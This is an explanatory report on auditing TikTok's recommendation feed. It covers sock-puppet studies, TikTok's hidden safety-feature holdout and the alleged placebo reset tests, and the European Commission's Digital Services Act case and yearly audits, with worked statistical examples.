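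Donated histories can also include people whose behaviour would be hard to script in a bot. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a research review, describes an analysis of more than a million videos from donated records. Users with eating disorders received disproportionately more videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, and more content promoting eating disorders. Their likes didn't explain the difference, but they may have lingered on such videos without liking them, which would also affect the feed. The analysis therefore doesn't show how much of this exposure the ranker caused.

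### Accounts posing as 13-year-olds

*Driven into the Darkness* (2023), a report by the human rights organisation Amnesty International, used more than 30 automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States, along with a manual test. Amnesty reported that within 20 minutes of an account being opened and signalling an interest in mental health, more than half the videos in its feed were about mental health struggles. Some of the videos recommended within an hour romanticised or encouraged suicide.

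In Amnesty International's follow-up in France, researchers manually operated three accounts registered as 13-year-olds, two girls and one boy. Its report, *Dragged into the rabbit hole*, concluded that TikTok was still directing young people who engaged with mental health content towards material about depression, self-harm and suicide.

These samples are small beside the 323 successful runs by Ibrahim and colleagues, or the roughly 200 sock puppets that Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, ran around the same election. Whether that matters depends on the claim. A single account is enough to show that TikTok can recommend such videos to a registered 13-year-old. Estimating how often it does so takes many more. If all n accounts in a random sample show a result, the lowest true rate still compatible with that, at 95 percent confidence, is

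0.05^(1/n)

This is 37 percent with three accounts and 90 percent with 30. These figures apply only to teenagers who behave as the test accounts did. For the effects on young people, Amnesty relied on testimony from them and their parents.

### Searching for the actions that steer a feed

All these auditors decided in advance how their accounts would behave. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, proposed a program that would find the most effective actions by reinforcement learning. The auditor chooses a target, such as sad videos about mental health, and a classifier gives each video a score from 0 to 1 for topic and another for sadness. The program's reward is

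1 − (distance from the target ÷ √2)

If the target is (1, 1), a cheerful cat video at (0.1, 0.1) scores 0.1 and a video at (0.9, 0.8) scores 0.84. Over thousands of videos, the program would learn whether skipping, watching, liking, bookmarking or reposting brings the feed closer to the target.

The researchers never ran that version on TikTok, because it needed too many videos and TikTok's bot detection interfered. They tested a simpler program that liked videos matching the target and skipped the rest. Each of the eight experiments, including a control that only scrolled, used one account and about 150 to 200 videos. The account targeting pet videos received three times as many of them as the control. Targeting sad videos on any topic made no visible difference, but targeting sad videos about mental health produced twice as many of them, and eventually three times as many. These results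 show that a simple script can steer the feed, but not that a program can discover the best way to do it.

### How long a result lasts

The level of amplification can change within weeks. In Baumann and colleagues' run-by-run data, gaming made up an average of 60 percent of the videos for gaming bots that started in June 2024 and 86 percent for those that started in July or August. For food bots, the on-topic share rose from 52 to 72 percent. These averages are higher than the study's overall figures, possibly because the run-by-run data leave out videos without text. The averages differed more by starting date than by topic. TikTok may have changed its ranker, the supply of videos may have changed, or the later accounts may have differed in some way that the researchers didn't notice.

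Random variation between accounts may explain some of this, but probably not all. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated several of their set-ups soon afterwards with new accounts, they found no significant differences. Over longer periods, even the direction of a result can change. Several earlier audits found that TikTok pushed users towards right-leaning content. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), which used 68 accounts controlled by language models, found instead that accounts interested in US politics gradually received more videos opposing their views. US political events may have caused the change, since they affect what people post.

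A company can also replace the ranker. According to *How TikTok Recommends Videos #FYP (September 2026)* (2026), a guide from the marketing company SocialPilot, TikTok's US feed moved in April 2026 to a model retrained only on American users' data. If so, every US result from 2024 and 2025 describes a system that no longer runs there. Academic publishing adds to the delay. The journal version of Baumann and colleagues' *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026) appeared in February 2026, eighteen months after the last bot stopped.

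Broad findings have lasted longer than specific ones. Audits from 2022 to 2026 agree that TikTok's feed responds to what an account watches, and several found that it does so within a few hundred videos. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) cites a 2025 audit in which accounts interested in food or beauty received more and more similar content. Claims about which signal matters most, how much of the feed a topic will fill, or which party benefits need a date and probably a new test before anyone relies on them.

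Nobody has measured how quickly such findings become outdated, because that would require running the same script at regular intervals for years. Mosnar and colleagues recommend repeated audits of this kind, but TikTok's defences against bots make them difficult. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest. They planned 567 runs, using new accounts on 21 phones every week for 27 weeks, but only 323 succeeded, and stricter bot detection ended their data collection after 11 November 2024.

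## TikTok's hidden test groups

Companies routinely run A/B tests, in which they give different users different versions of a product to see which works better. But audits that compare several bots on TikTok usually treat the app as a single system. In 2026, reporters and state lawyers revealed two kinds of TikTok test involving safety features. In one, TikTok withheld a safeguard from about 15 million people. In the other, according to the state of New York, it gave some users a reset tool that did nothing.

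### A safeguard withheld from one user in ten

In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to "interrupt repetitive patterns" of videos on subjects such as extreme dieting and loneliness, which might do harm when shown in clusters. By early 2022, it had given the new version to 90 percent of US users. The other 10 percent stayed on the old version as a holdout group, users from whom a company withholds a change to measure its effect. Carville's *TikTok Withheld a Safety Feature From Millions* (Bloomberg Businessweek, 2026) made the holdout public in August 2026, based on a 14-page review that TikTok's safety and algorithm teams wrote in March 2023 and that is under court seal.

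The reviewers called the test a "backtest". Companies often try a change on a few users before giving it to everyone. In a backtest, they launch the change widely and keep a small group on the old version to confirm that the change works. That would explain the 90/10 split. *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, a Pixel Envy blog post, described the split as odd because Google starts with small groups.

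TikTok's staff and its spokespeople gave different reasons for the test. The reviewers described "a delicate balance" between safety and the ability to measure the effect on daily active users and other core metrics. TikTok told Bloomberg Businessweek that the test was routine and evaluated whether safety changes were working as intended. One comparison can show both whether a safeguard reduces harmful clusters and whether it causes users to leave, so both accounts can be true. It is unclear what TikTok would have done if the safer feed had lowered its core metrics.

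The reviewers recommended shrinking the holdout to less than 1 percent of users and keeping each person in it for seven days instead of six months or a year. An update to the review warned that a group one-tenth the size still left at least 1.8 million US users without the safeguard. Shorter tests may also expose more people, each for less time. If TikTok drew a new 1 percent at random every week, 41 percent of accounts (1 − 0.99⁵²) would spend at least one week a year in the holdout. A former leader of a TikTok trust and safety team told Bloomberg Businessweek that such tests are common, but that this group was much too large and the company should have excluded minors and dangerous content.

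### One account's feed

TikTok wrote the review because the magazine had asked about a 16-year-old in New York State who died by suicide in February 2022. The company had randomly selected the teenager's account for the holdout on 25 January. The reviewers analysed 7,563 videos that TikTok had served to the account in the last two weeks, about 540 a day. They found that 73 percent had themes such as mental health struggles, suicide awareness or sadness over a breakup, but didn't break TikTok's rules. Almost 10 percent broke the rules, which ban content that promotes or normalises suicide or self-harm.

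The reviewers concluded that the account had fallen into a "filter bubble" of repetitive content, and that TikTok's measures against such bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design". They thought that searches for songs about loneliness and hopelessness had probably caused the ranker to keep recommending similar material. This is unusually direct evidence of an exposure loop, because it comes from employees who could reconstruct the account's history. Removing forbidden videos would not have been enough, because most of the sad videos were individually acceptable under TikTok's rules. The safeguard was meant to deal with their accumulation.

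A single account can't show how much difference the safeguard would have made. As the Pixel Envy post concedes, someone in the other 90 percent who made the same searches might also have received many such videos. The review also can't establish what part the feed played in the death. TikTok told Congress in May 2023 that it did not believe use of the platform had caused users to die by suicide. In August 2026, the company said it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and continued to invest in detecting and removing harmful content. It also said it had since refined how it runs such tests, but didn't explain how.

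### The alleged placebo tool

New York sued TikTok in 2024, accusing it among other things of misleading the public about its "Refresh" feature (City & State, 2024). The state added new allegations in August 2026, and a judge later ordered their release. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026), a Reuters report, describes these allegations, which concern tools such as "Algo Refresh". This tool is supposed to reset recommendations for users who want to escape unwanted or harmful content.

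According to the lawsuit, TikTok repeatedly ran tests in 2023 on thousands of users, including teenagers and children, who had turned on a tool that TikTok said would reset their recommendations. Some received a "ghost" or placebo version, so they believed the tool was on, but their feeds did not change. TikTok allegedly compared them with users of the working version to study how long people stayed on the app and what happened to advertising revenue. A product manager objected in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". The state also alleges that even the working version changed recommendations only temporarily.

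People who ask for a reset are probably unhappier with their feeds than people who don't, so comparing the two groups would mix the effect of the tool with the reasons for using it. Giving a placebo to some of the people who ask avoids this problem, because everyone in the comparison has asked for a reset. Medical researchers also use placebos, but they normally tell participants that they might receive one. New York's complaint is that TikTok's users thought the tool was working.

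TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. It says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new products and features to see how they work in the real world. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, quotes a court filing in which TikTok confirmed that in some tests part of its traffic "continued to receive the original experience". The company denied that this made the app less safe for those users, but New York's attorney general, Letitia James, argues that it made their experience "less safe by design".

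If the allegation is true, an outsider testing the reset tool could have concluded that it was broken for everyone when TikTok had disabled it only for certain accounts. The same uncertainty affects tests of other controls. In five of their 15 runs, Kaplan and colleagues found that pressing "Not interested" worked no better than skipping videos. Nothing suggests that TikTok used a placebo for that button, and chance could explain the result, but the researchers had only black-box access and could not check.

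### No single ranker to audit

With test groups, the ranker A_θ from the earlier notation also depends on g, the group to which the platform has assigned the account:

A_θ,g(S_i, H_i,t−1) → probabilities over the items the account may see next

An account's test group is an unlisted input to the recommender, and it can have many values. A platform that runs ten independent tests with two versions each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. Two accounts with the same age, city, phone and viewing history can therefore be assigned different rankers at the same time.

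Suppose that a platform holds out a share h of its users and assigns test accounts at random and independently, just like anyone else's. The chance that n accounts include none from the holdout is

(1 − h)ⁿ

| Size of holdout | Chance that 6 accounts miss it | Chance that 20 accounts miss it | Accounts needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 94% | 82% | 299 |
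| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 2,995 |

Kaplan and colleagues created six new accounts for each run. If a 10 percent holdout had been in place, about seven of their 15 runs would have included at least one account from it. Shrinking the holdout to 1 percent, as TikTok's reviewers recommended, protects more users but makes the group much harder for an outsider to reach.

Random assignment is a strong assumption. If the platform assigns groups by device, 29 accounts on one phone count as a single draw. If it excludes new accounts or suspected bots from its tests, creating more new sock puppets won't get an auditor into the holdout. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal requested the selection rules for TikTok's test, among other details, in an August 2026 letter (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026).

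Even if one of the auditor's accounts is in the holdout, the auditor can't tell which one, because an unusual feed could come from the test group or from chance. In the 2024 audit of gaming and food bots, accounts that followed the same rule ended up with opposite feeds, and nobody could say why. Copying one history to many accounts, as Kaplan and colleagues did, would make an outlier easier to spot because it removes differences in past viewing, but the auditor still wouldn't know what the platform had changed for that account. An audit of cooking videos would also miss a test that affects only sad videos.

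Averaging over accounts creates another problem. Suppose that sad videos make up 20 percent of a feed with the safeguard and 60 percent without it, for accounts that behave identically. With a 10 percent holdout, the expected average is

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 percent

This average is correct for the platform as a whole, but it describes neither system. It slightly understates the safeguard's effect and hides the much worse feeds of the people who don't have it.

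Small audits can also find differences that aren't there. Suppose an auditor compares five accounts registered as 16-year-olds with five registered as 30-year-olds, and the ranker doesn't use age. The two sets have a 54 percent chance of containing unequal numbers of holdout accounts. In the example above, one extra holdout account raises the average for its set by 8 percentage points, which the auditor could mistake for an effect of age. Using many more accounts reduces this error.

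Hidden test groups are most likely to mislead audits that use a single account. In 2021, before TikTok launched the safeguard, The Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts on the app. One account engaged with posts about depression, and within about 36 minutes, 93 percent of the videos in its feed were about sad topics, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. If the newspaper had repeated this with one account in early 2022 and again seen 93 percent, it could not have known whether the safeguard had failed or had never applied to that account.

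### Why the company's own test is better evidence

An auditor testing whether a safeguard weakens an exposure loop would ideally compare two large groups of real people who differ only in whether they have the safeguard. TikTok's holdout made that comparison possible. TikTok assigned users at random, and both groups used the app during the same months, so neither users' earlier tastes nor a change in the supply of videos could explain a difference between the groups. If repetitive sad videos were less common in the feeds of the 90 percent who had the safeguard, the safeguard was the cause.

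A holdout this large can also detect very small changes. If 10 percent was 15 million people, TikTok had about 150 million US users. If half of them open the app on a given day, the smallest detectable change in daily use would be about 0.04 percentage points with 15 million people in the holdout and about 0.11 points with 1.5 million. Both figures assume a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real change. This supports the criticism that the group was larger than it needed to be, at least for measuring overall engagement. Outcomes that affect very few users, such as feeds dominated by suicide content, require larger groups.

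Internal tests can also show that a safeguard barely works. TikTok tested a tool that set a default time prompt at 60 minutes a day, and average use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024). Sock puppets could not have measured this effect, because a script decides when they stop watching. A regulator that doubts TikTok's safeguards, as the European Commission does, could learn more from one such test than from thousands of sock puppets.

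A holdout measures only the effect of one change to the ranker. The group without the safeguard still has a personalised feed, so the comparison can't show TikTok's overall effect on people. Feed and usage records also don't show whether anyone's tastes changed. To measure that, the company would have to add surveys or randomly chosen videos, as in the cookery example. The slow loop may also blur the comparison. If TikTok trains a shared model on both groups' reactions, what the holdout group watches can influence everyone else's recommendations.

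The company also chooses what to measure and what to release. The senators asked TikTok for the full results of the experiment, including any differences in how much harmful repetitive content the groups saw. The reporting on the sealed review showed that the test existed and why TikTok ran it, but not whether the safeguard worked.

### How the tests became public

These tests came to light through journalism and lawsuits rather than audits. TikTok doesn't usually examine individual viewing histories, and it reconstructed this one in a review only after journalists asked for comment in March 2023. Plaintiffs suing TikTok, Meta, Snap and Google later obtained the review through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The four companies produced more than 6 million documents over two years. The court sealed the review, but its contents leaked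 to Bloomberg Businessweek, which published them more than four years after the holdout test began. The account of the placebo tests became public when the judge unsealed New York's complaint.

After a hearing in March 2023, members of Congress asked TikTok to list all cases in which A/B testing of its algorithm had harmed users. The company replied in May that safety was of the utmost importance and that its content rules also applied during tests. It did not mention the holdout, which its staff had described in writing two months earlier. TikTok's former trust and safety team leader, who worked there when the holdout began, told Bloomberg Businessweek that he hadn't been aware of it.

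## The European Commission's case against TikTok and the yearly audits

The public learned about TikTok's hidden test groups because some documents leaked and a judge unsealed others. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets regulators demand such documents from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, used this power to investigate TikTok. In November 2026, it accused the company of failing to deal with the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. Officials described this as EU regulators' first direct challenge to the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

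### What a platform must disclose

Five articles of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) matter most for auditing a recommender.

| Article | What the platform must do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the recommender's main parameters | Everyone, in the terms and conditions |
| 34 | Assess the risks its service creates for society | The Commission, then the public |
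| 35 | Reduce those risks | The Commission, then the public |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | The Commission, then the public |
| 40 | Provide data and explanations | Regulators and qualifying researchers |

Under Article 27, a platform must describe the "main parameters" of its recommender in plain language, along with any options users have to change them. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the description must include at least the criteria that are "most significant" in determining what a user sees and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance.

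This leaves most of a ranker unlisted. A platform could write that it considers likes and replies, and that replies count for more. In the earlier example, post A ranks higher if a reply is worth two likes and post B ranks higher if it is worth more than three, and the platform's description is true in both cases.

The word "main" also lets a company leave out weak signals that matter in combination. Suppose four signals each determine 10 percent of a typical score and 60 others determine 1 percent each. The company could list only the four, although the other 60 together determine 60 percent of the score. Article 27 also doesn't explicitly require a company to reveal its test groups or the point at which a safeguard begins to act. A 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog described Article 27 as some progress, but noted that details of how recommendations work were still scarce.

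Article 40 provides more information, but only to regulators and qualifying researchers. Regulators can require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study the risks covered by Article 34 and the measures taken under Article 35. A platform can ask for a request to be changed if fulfilling it would expose trade secrets or weaken the platform's security. Researchers who meet a shorter list of conditions are entitled to data that is already publicly accessible on the platform. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to this public data (Bot Mutiny, *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act*, 2026).

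The rabbit hole case is based on Articles 34 and 35. Under these articles, a very large platform must assess several kinds of "systemic risk" at least once a year, and how the design of its recommender affects them. The risks include actual or foreseeable harm to minors, public health and people's mental well-being. The platform must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them.

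### The finding of 6 November 2026

The European Commission alleges that TikTok's recommender creates a loop of repeated exposure. The recommender personalises the feed using what people watch and like, so it shows more weight-loss videos to someone who repeatedly watches or likes them. The Commission objects that this repetition can damage mental health when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

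The alleged breaches concern TikTok's response to this loop. Officials told journalists that the company had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but had not analysed them properly. The Commission also considers TikTok's safeguards ineffective. In its view, the "dispersion" system that is supposed to vary the feed doesn't sufficiently reduce how often similar videos appear, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

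Two of these objections match evidence from elsewhere. New York alleges that the working version of TikTok's reset tool changed recommendations only temporarily. Kaplan and colleagues found that the "Not interested" button usually reduced a topic's share of the feed, but the topic often came back once an account started watching it again. Their experiment covered cooking, fitness and betting, so it supports the Commission's account of how the control behaves but not its claims about mental health.

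Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as clips from the "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" trends. This makes the case harder to win on the content of any single video, but it tests the ranker more directly. If the videos had broken the rules, TikTok could have answered that its moderators had missed them and promised to remove more. With permitted videos, investigators can object only to how many the ranker puts in one person's feed.

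TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and accused the Commission of misrepresenting how its platform works, Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The company pointed to its record of protecting users and giving them "direct and intuitive control". It did not publicly identify which statements about its system it considered wrong.

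The finding was still preliminary on 30 November, when a social media post by the European Commission (2026) described TikTok as "preliminarily found in breach". TikTok can examine the investigation file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before it decides. The Commission's first fine under the Act, against X in December 2025, came about 17 months after its preliminary findings in that case.

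The Commission could fine TikTok up to 6 percent of its annual worldwide turnover for a breach. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped to reach a turnover of $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). If the limit is based on ByteDance's turnover, it could be about $11 billion. The case could also end without a fine. In December 2025, the Commission closed a separate part of the same proceedings, on advertising transparency, after TikTok made binding commitments.

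### Twenty thousand videos and a secret method

The Commission's investigators had far more than the black-box access of academic auditors. They had TikTok's own records, according to Martin, and they brought in psychiatrists, psychologists and system-design experts to help study about 20,000 videos. Officials said they had spent two and a half years building their investigative tools. They would not describe their testing methods because platforms could use the details to game the tests.

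The specialists probably helped most by judging which videos become harmful in large numbers, which bots do badly. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to sort videos into gaming and food, but that only required recognising a topic from the accompanying text. Deciding whether a cheerful video about a small lunch belongs to a harmful series takes clinical judgement. But a psychiatrist who assesses a video has not measured what it did to a viewer, so this part of the evidence concerns only the feed's contents.

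How much 20,000 videos can show depends on how many accounts they came from. Videos in the same feed resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number drawn from separate feeds. A standard approximation is

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of videos, m is the number from each account, and ρ measures how strongly videos from one account resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose the investigators wanted to estimate the share of body-image videos across a group of accounts, the true share was about half, and ρ was 0.3.

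| Where the 20,000 videos came from | Effective sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Each from a separate account | 20,000 | ±0.7 points |
| 1,000 accounts, 20 videos each | about 2,990 | ±1.8 points |
| 100 accounts, 200 videos each | about 330 | ±5.4 points |

Even the largest of these margins would be small enough to show that a feed had filled with one subject, but too wide to show that a safeguard had lowered the share by two or three points. The number of accounts also matters because a few accounts could easily miss a hidden test group, even one whose version of the ranker is used for millions of people.

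The case for secrecy is strong. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly while it lasted. A platform could do the same to test accounts it had learned to recognise. Suppose sad videos make up 60 percent of the feed for real users who behave in a certain way, but the platform spots 80 percent of the regulator's accounts and shows them only 10 percent. The regulator would measure

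0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 percent

and conclude that the problem was a third of its true size. Nobody has shown that TikTok does this, though it does detect and ban bots, as Mosnar and colleagues found.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the method for mistakes, which are common in this field. On YouTube, a single starting video affected recommendations more than a whole viewing history did, and on TikTok an entire audit may have tested likes and follows that never reached the ranker. The Commission's investigators may have avoided these problems, especially since they had TikTok's own data to check against, but readers of a press release can't tell whether they did.

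TikTok will be able to see more than the public because the Digital Services Act gives an accused company access to the Commission's file. That access excludes the Commission's internal documents, so the two sides may dispute how much of the testing method TikTok can examine. If the Commission imposes a fine, TikTok can challenge it before the EU's courts. The Commission could help everyone else assess the tests by publishing the number of accounts, the rule they followed and the range of results, while withholding details that would let a platform recognise the accounts.

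### When an auditor can do without the algorithm

One official told journalists that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm" because the investigators had enough information without it. This is right for much of the case. An auditor can watch the feed to find out whether similar videos appear after repeated viewing, or whether a topic returns after a refresh. Knowing the ranker's weights would not make these observations more accurate.

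The statement is less convincing for the claim that TikTok's ranker puts viewing time ahead of users' stated choices. That claim is about how the system works internally, and different internal workings can produce the same feed. Suppose a dieting video competes with a cooking video that scores 0.30. The dieting video's score is a prediction based on viewing time, minus a penalty because the user once pressed "not interested".

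| Explanation | Dieting video's score at first | Dieting video's score a month later |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty fades | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Viewing outweighs the penalty | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |

In both cases, the button works at first because the dieting video scores below 0.30. A month later the video is back on top, and to the user, the button seems to have stopped working. The two explanations call for different repairs, though. TikTok should make the penalty last if it fades, or limit the influence of viewing time if continued viewing has outweighed the penalty.

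An experiment could partly separate the two explanations. After pressing the button, some accounts would skip every dieting video and others would watch them to the end. If the videos came back for both groups, a fading penalty would be the more likely explanation, but if they came back only for the accounts that kept watching, viewing time would be. The experiment by Kaplan and colleagues is similar and suggests that viewing has an effect. But a fading penalty could also contribute, and only TikTok's code or documents could show how much each matters.

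The Commission had such documents, and it can order a platform to give it access to its databases and algorithms. The official's remark therefore means that internal records and data, together with tests of the feed, can be enough to build a case without the full ranking code. Somebody with only a few phones and a script couldn't necessarily have built the same case.

### What the Commission does and doesn't have to prove

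The Commission has to show that the risk from TikTok's recommender was real or foreseeable, that TikTok did not assess it diligently, and that its safeguards fell short of what the law requires. It doesn't have to show that the feed changed what anybody wants. It also doesn't have to show how much total harm the feed caused, because Article 34 covers foreseeable as well as actual harm.

The finding therefore relies on the first two of the four claims about feeds, that the feed responds to behaviour and that it reinforces itself. It adds a claim about health, that many similar videos can hurt a person even if one would not. This can be true without any preference shift. If the favoured topic in the 60/40 example were extreme dieting, the repetition might harm the user even if their desire for dieting videos had not grown.

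The Commission can fine TikTok without proving manipulation, because it only has to show that TikTok broke the law intentionally or negligently. A company can be negligent about an effect it neither planned nor profited from.

Some of the public statements are stronger than the legal case. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the algorithm serves "more of the same" every time a user scrolls or likes a video. Academic audits found a less regular pattern. The gaming bots' feeds levelled off at about two-thirds gaming, and in the audit by Ibrahim and colleagues, political content jumped and then declined. A feed that levels off at two-thirds could still breach the law if the videos concern self-harm.

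TikTok's best legal defence may be proportionality. Many people enjoy sad songs or want to hear from others with the same illness, and a strict limit on such videos would also affect them. Article 35 requires platforms to consider the effect of their safeguards on fundamental rights, which include the freedom to receive information. TikTok could argue that it reasonably balanced the interests of these users against those of users at risk. To support this, it would need to show how often its safeguard intervenes and for whom, but its published risk report has little on either.

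### A safeguard without a threshold

TikTok's 2025 risk report to the EU has a section on what it calls "Concentrated Content", which *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines in detail. In that section, TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what a person sees, and that repeated viewing may harm well-being even when every video complies with its rules. The company and the Commission therefore largely agree that the risk exists.

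The main safeguard is a set of "dispersion models" that avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that could become a problem in large numbers. The report doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates, how many videos make a series, or what counts as "similar". On the first point, it states only that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

These missing details can change the result severalfold. For example, an account might receive 540 videos a day, about as many as the New York teenager's account did, and all of them would be sad if the ranker had no limit.

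| Hypothetical dispersion rule | Most sad videos per day |
|---|---|
| At most 1 sad video in every 10 | 54 |
| At most 3 sad videos in every 10 | 162 |
| At most 2 in every 10 on each of three themes: loneliness, breakups and depression | 324 |

TikTok's description fits all three rules. The third rule has a lower limit per theme than the second, but it allows twice as many sad videos because the limit applies to each of the three themes separately. A reader of the risk report can't tell which rule is closest to the real one, or whether the real limit is looser than all three.

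A more basic flaw is that the report's evidence doesn't measure whether the safeguard works. TikTok rates the risk as "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them, and supports the lower rating with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows. As Isola points out, removal figures can't show whether a user still receives a fifth video on the same theme.

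The teenager's feed shows the difference, since TikTok's rules allowed most of the sad videos in it. If TikTok had removed every forbidden video and the ranker had replaced each with a permitted one on the same theme, the share of distressing material would not have fallen.

The ratings are also too broad. TikTok gives a single set to a category called "Online Engagement Risks", which combines repeated exposure with excessive use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. Better moderation of dangerous challenges could therefore lower the category's rating even if the feed became more repetitive. For adults, the report attributes part of the risk to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". User behaviour is half of an exposure loop, and Article 34 requires the company to examine the other half, the design of the recommender.

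According to Isola, TikTok measures how many people adopt its user controls, not what the controls change. Adoption is an especially weak measure for a reset button, because people might press the button more often if it didn't work, which would raise the adoption figures.

TikTok may have good reasons to keep the exact threshold private. Someone who knew it could, for instance, promote diet videos by varying the wording and music just enough for the system to treat them as different themes. TikTok could keep the threshold private and still report the percentage of teenagers who received more than 50 videos on one sensitive theme in a week, and how that percentage differed between users with and without dispersion. The company ran a comparison of this kind in 2022, when its US holdout group lacked such a safeguard.

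### Changing which signals count

The Commission wants TikTok to redesign its feed. At this stage, it has asked the company to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make user controls easier to find, and test the ranker regularly. These demands deal more with how the recommender works than the Commission's February finding against TikTok did. That finding concerned "addictive" features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, as well as the personalised feed (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026)).

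Removing viewing time as a signal would matter most for people who linger on videos without liking them. The analysis of donated histories from users with eating disorders suggests that such people exist, because their likes didn't explain why they received so many videos about dieting. The change would matter less for somebody who likes every sad video they see, because a ranker that learns only from likes still has an exposure loop.

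In September 2026, the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, a law under which engagement signals could no longer be a platform's only basis for choosing what children see. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. A platform would no longer rely solely on engagement if it calculated 99 percent of a video's score from engagement and 1 percent from interests that a child chose when signing up. Unless the final law sets a minimum for the other signals, an auditor would need to know the weights to tell a real change from a token one.

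### What the yearly audits can establish

The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether they comply with its obligations, from advertising rules to risk assessment (EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*). The auditor is entitled to the relevant data and can visit the company's premises. In principle, the auditor could see the dispersion threshold, the weights and the results of internal tests, which makes the audit the best regular opportunity for anyone outside the company to examine the feedback loop directly.

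The auditor ends with one of three opinions, and the official law site EUR-Lex summarises what they mean:

- "Positive" means that the platform complies.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complies, but the auditor has remarks or suggests improvements.
- "Negative" means that it doesn't comply, and the auditor has to advise it on how to improve.

The auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each obligation, then combines them into an overall opinion. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform could therefore get a negative opinion because of a fault in its advertising archive, even if its recommender passed. For the rabbit hole question, the separate conclusions on Articles 27, 34 and 35 are more useful than the overall opinion.

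Those three conclusions also mean different things. A positive conclusion on Article 27 means that the published description of the ranker meets the legal standard, though it may omit any number of weights. A positive conclusion on Article 34 means that the company studied its risks diligently, even if it found that they are high. Article 35 is the only one of the three that concerns whether a safeguard works.

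The regulation requires auditors to reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which in auditing means a high but not absolute level of confidence, with no number attached. An auditor who gives a positive opinion doesn't state an error rate, whereas a statistician who tests a safeguard can state that the method would give a false alarm 5 percent of the time. Readers therefore can't work out how often auditors' positive opinions are wrong.

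Auditors have considerable freedom in how they reach that level. They can draw evidence from documents, databases, IT systems, interviews or tests, including experiments on an algorithmic system. The regulation has specific rules for auditing risk assessments and safeguards. But an auditor who only read the company's policies and interviewed its engineers could write "positive" just like one who followed thousands of accounts for a month. The description of the methods is therefore the part of an audit report to read first. Article 37 requires it, along with a description of the elements examined, according to Prighter's copy of the law.

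A convincing test of TikTok's dispersion system would be fairly small. Suppose that 1 percent of users currently receive a long run of sad videos in a given week, and the auditor wants to know whether a stricter threshold would reduce this to 0.8 percent. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the auditor would need about 35,000 people in each of two groups. TikTok's US holdout had about 15 million people. Nobody would lose a safeguard, because one group would keep the current threshold and the other would get the stricter one.

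Such a test would show whether a change in the ranker makes the feed less repetitive, but not whether users' preferences have shifted, and none of the three opinions requires the auditor to check for that. A platform that had changed its users' tastes could receive a positive opinion if it had assessed its risks diligently and taken effective measures against them.

The audited company also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives an auditor that wants to be hired again a reason to avoid a harsh opinion. The Act limits this problem by banning fees that depend on the result and barring the same firm from auditing a platform for more than ten years in a row. The long list of separate obligations also helps, because the auditor has to defend a conclusion on each. But none of these rules forces an auditor to run an expensive experiment when interviews might satisfy the standard.

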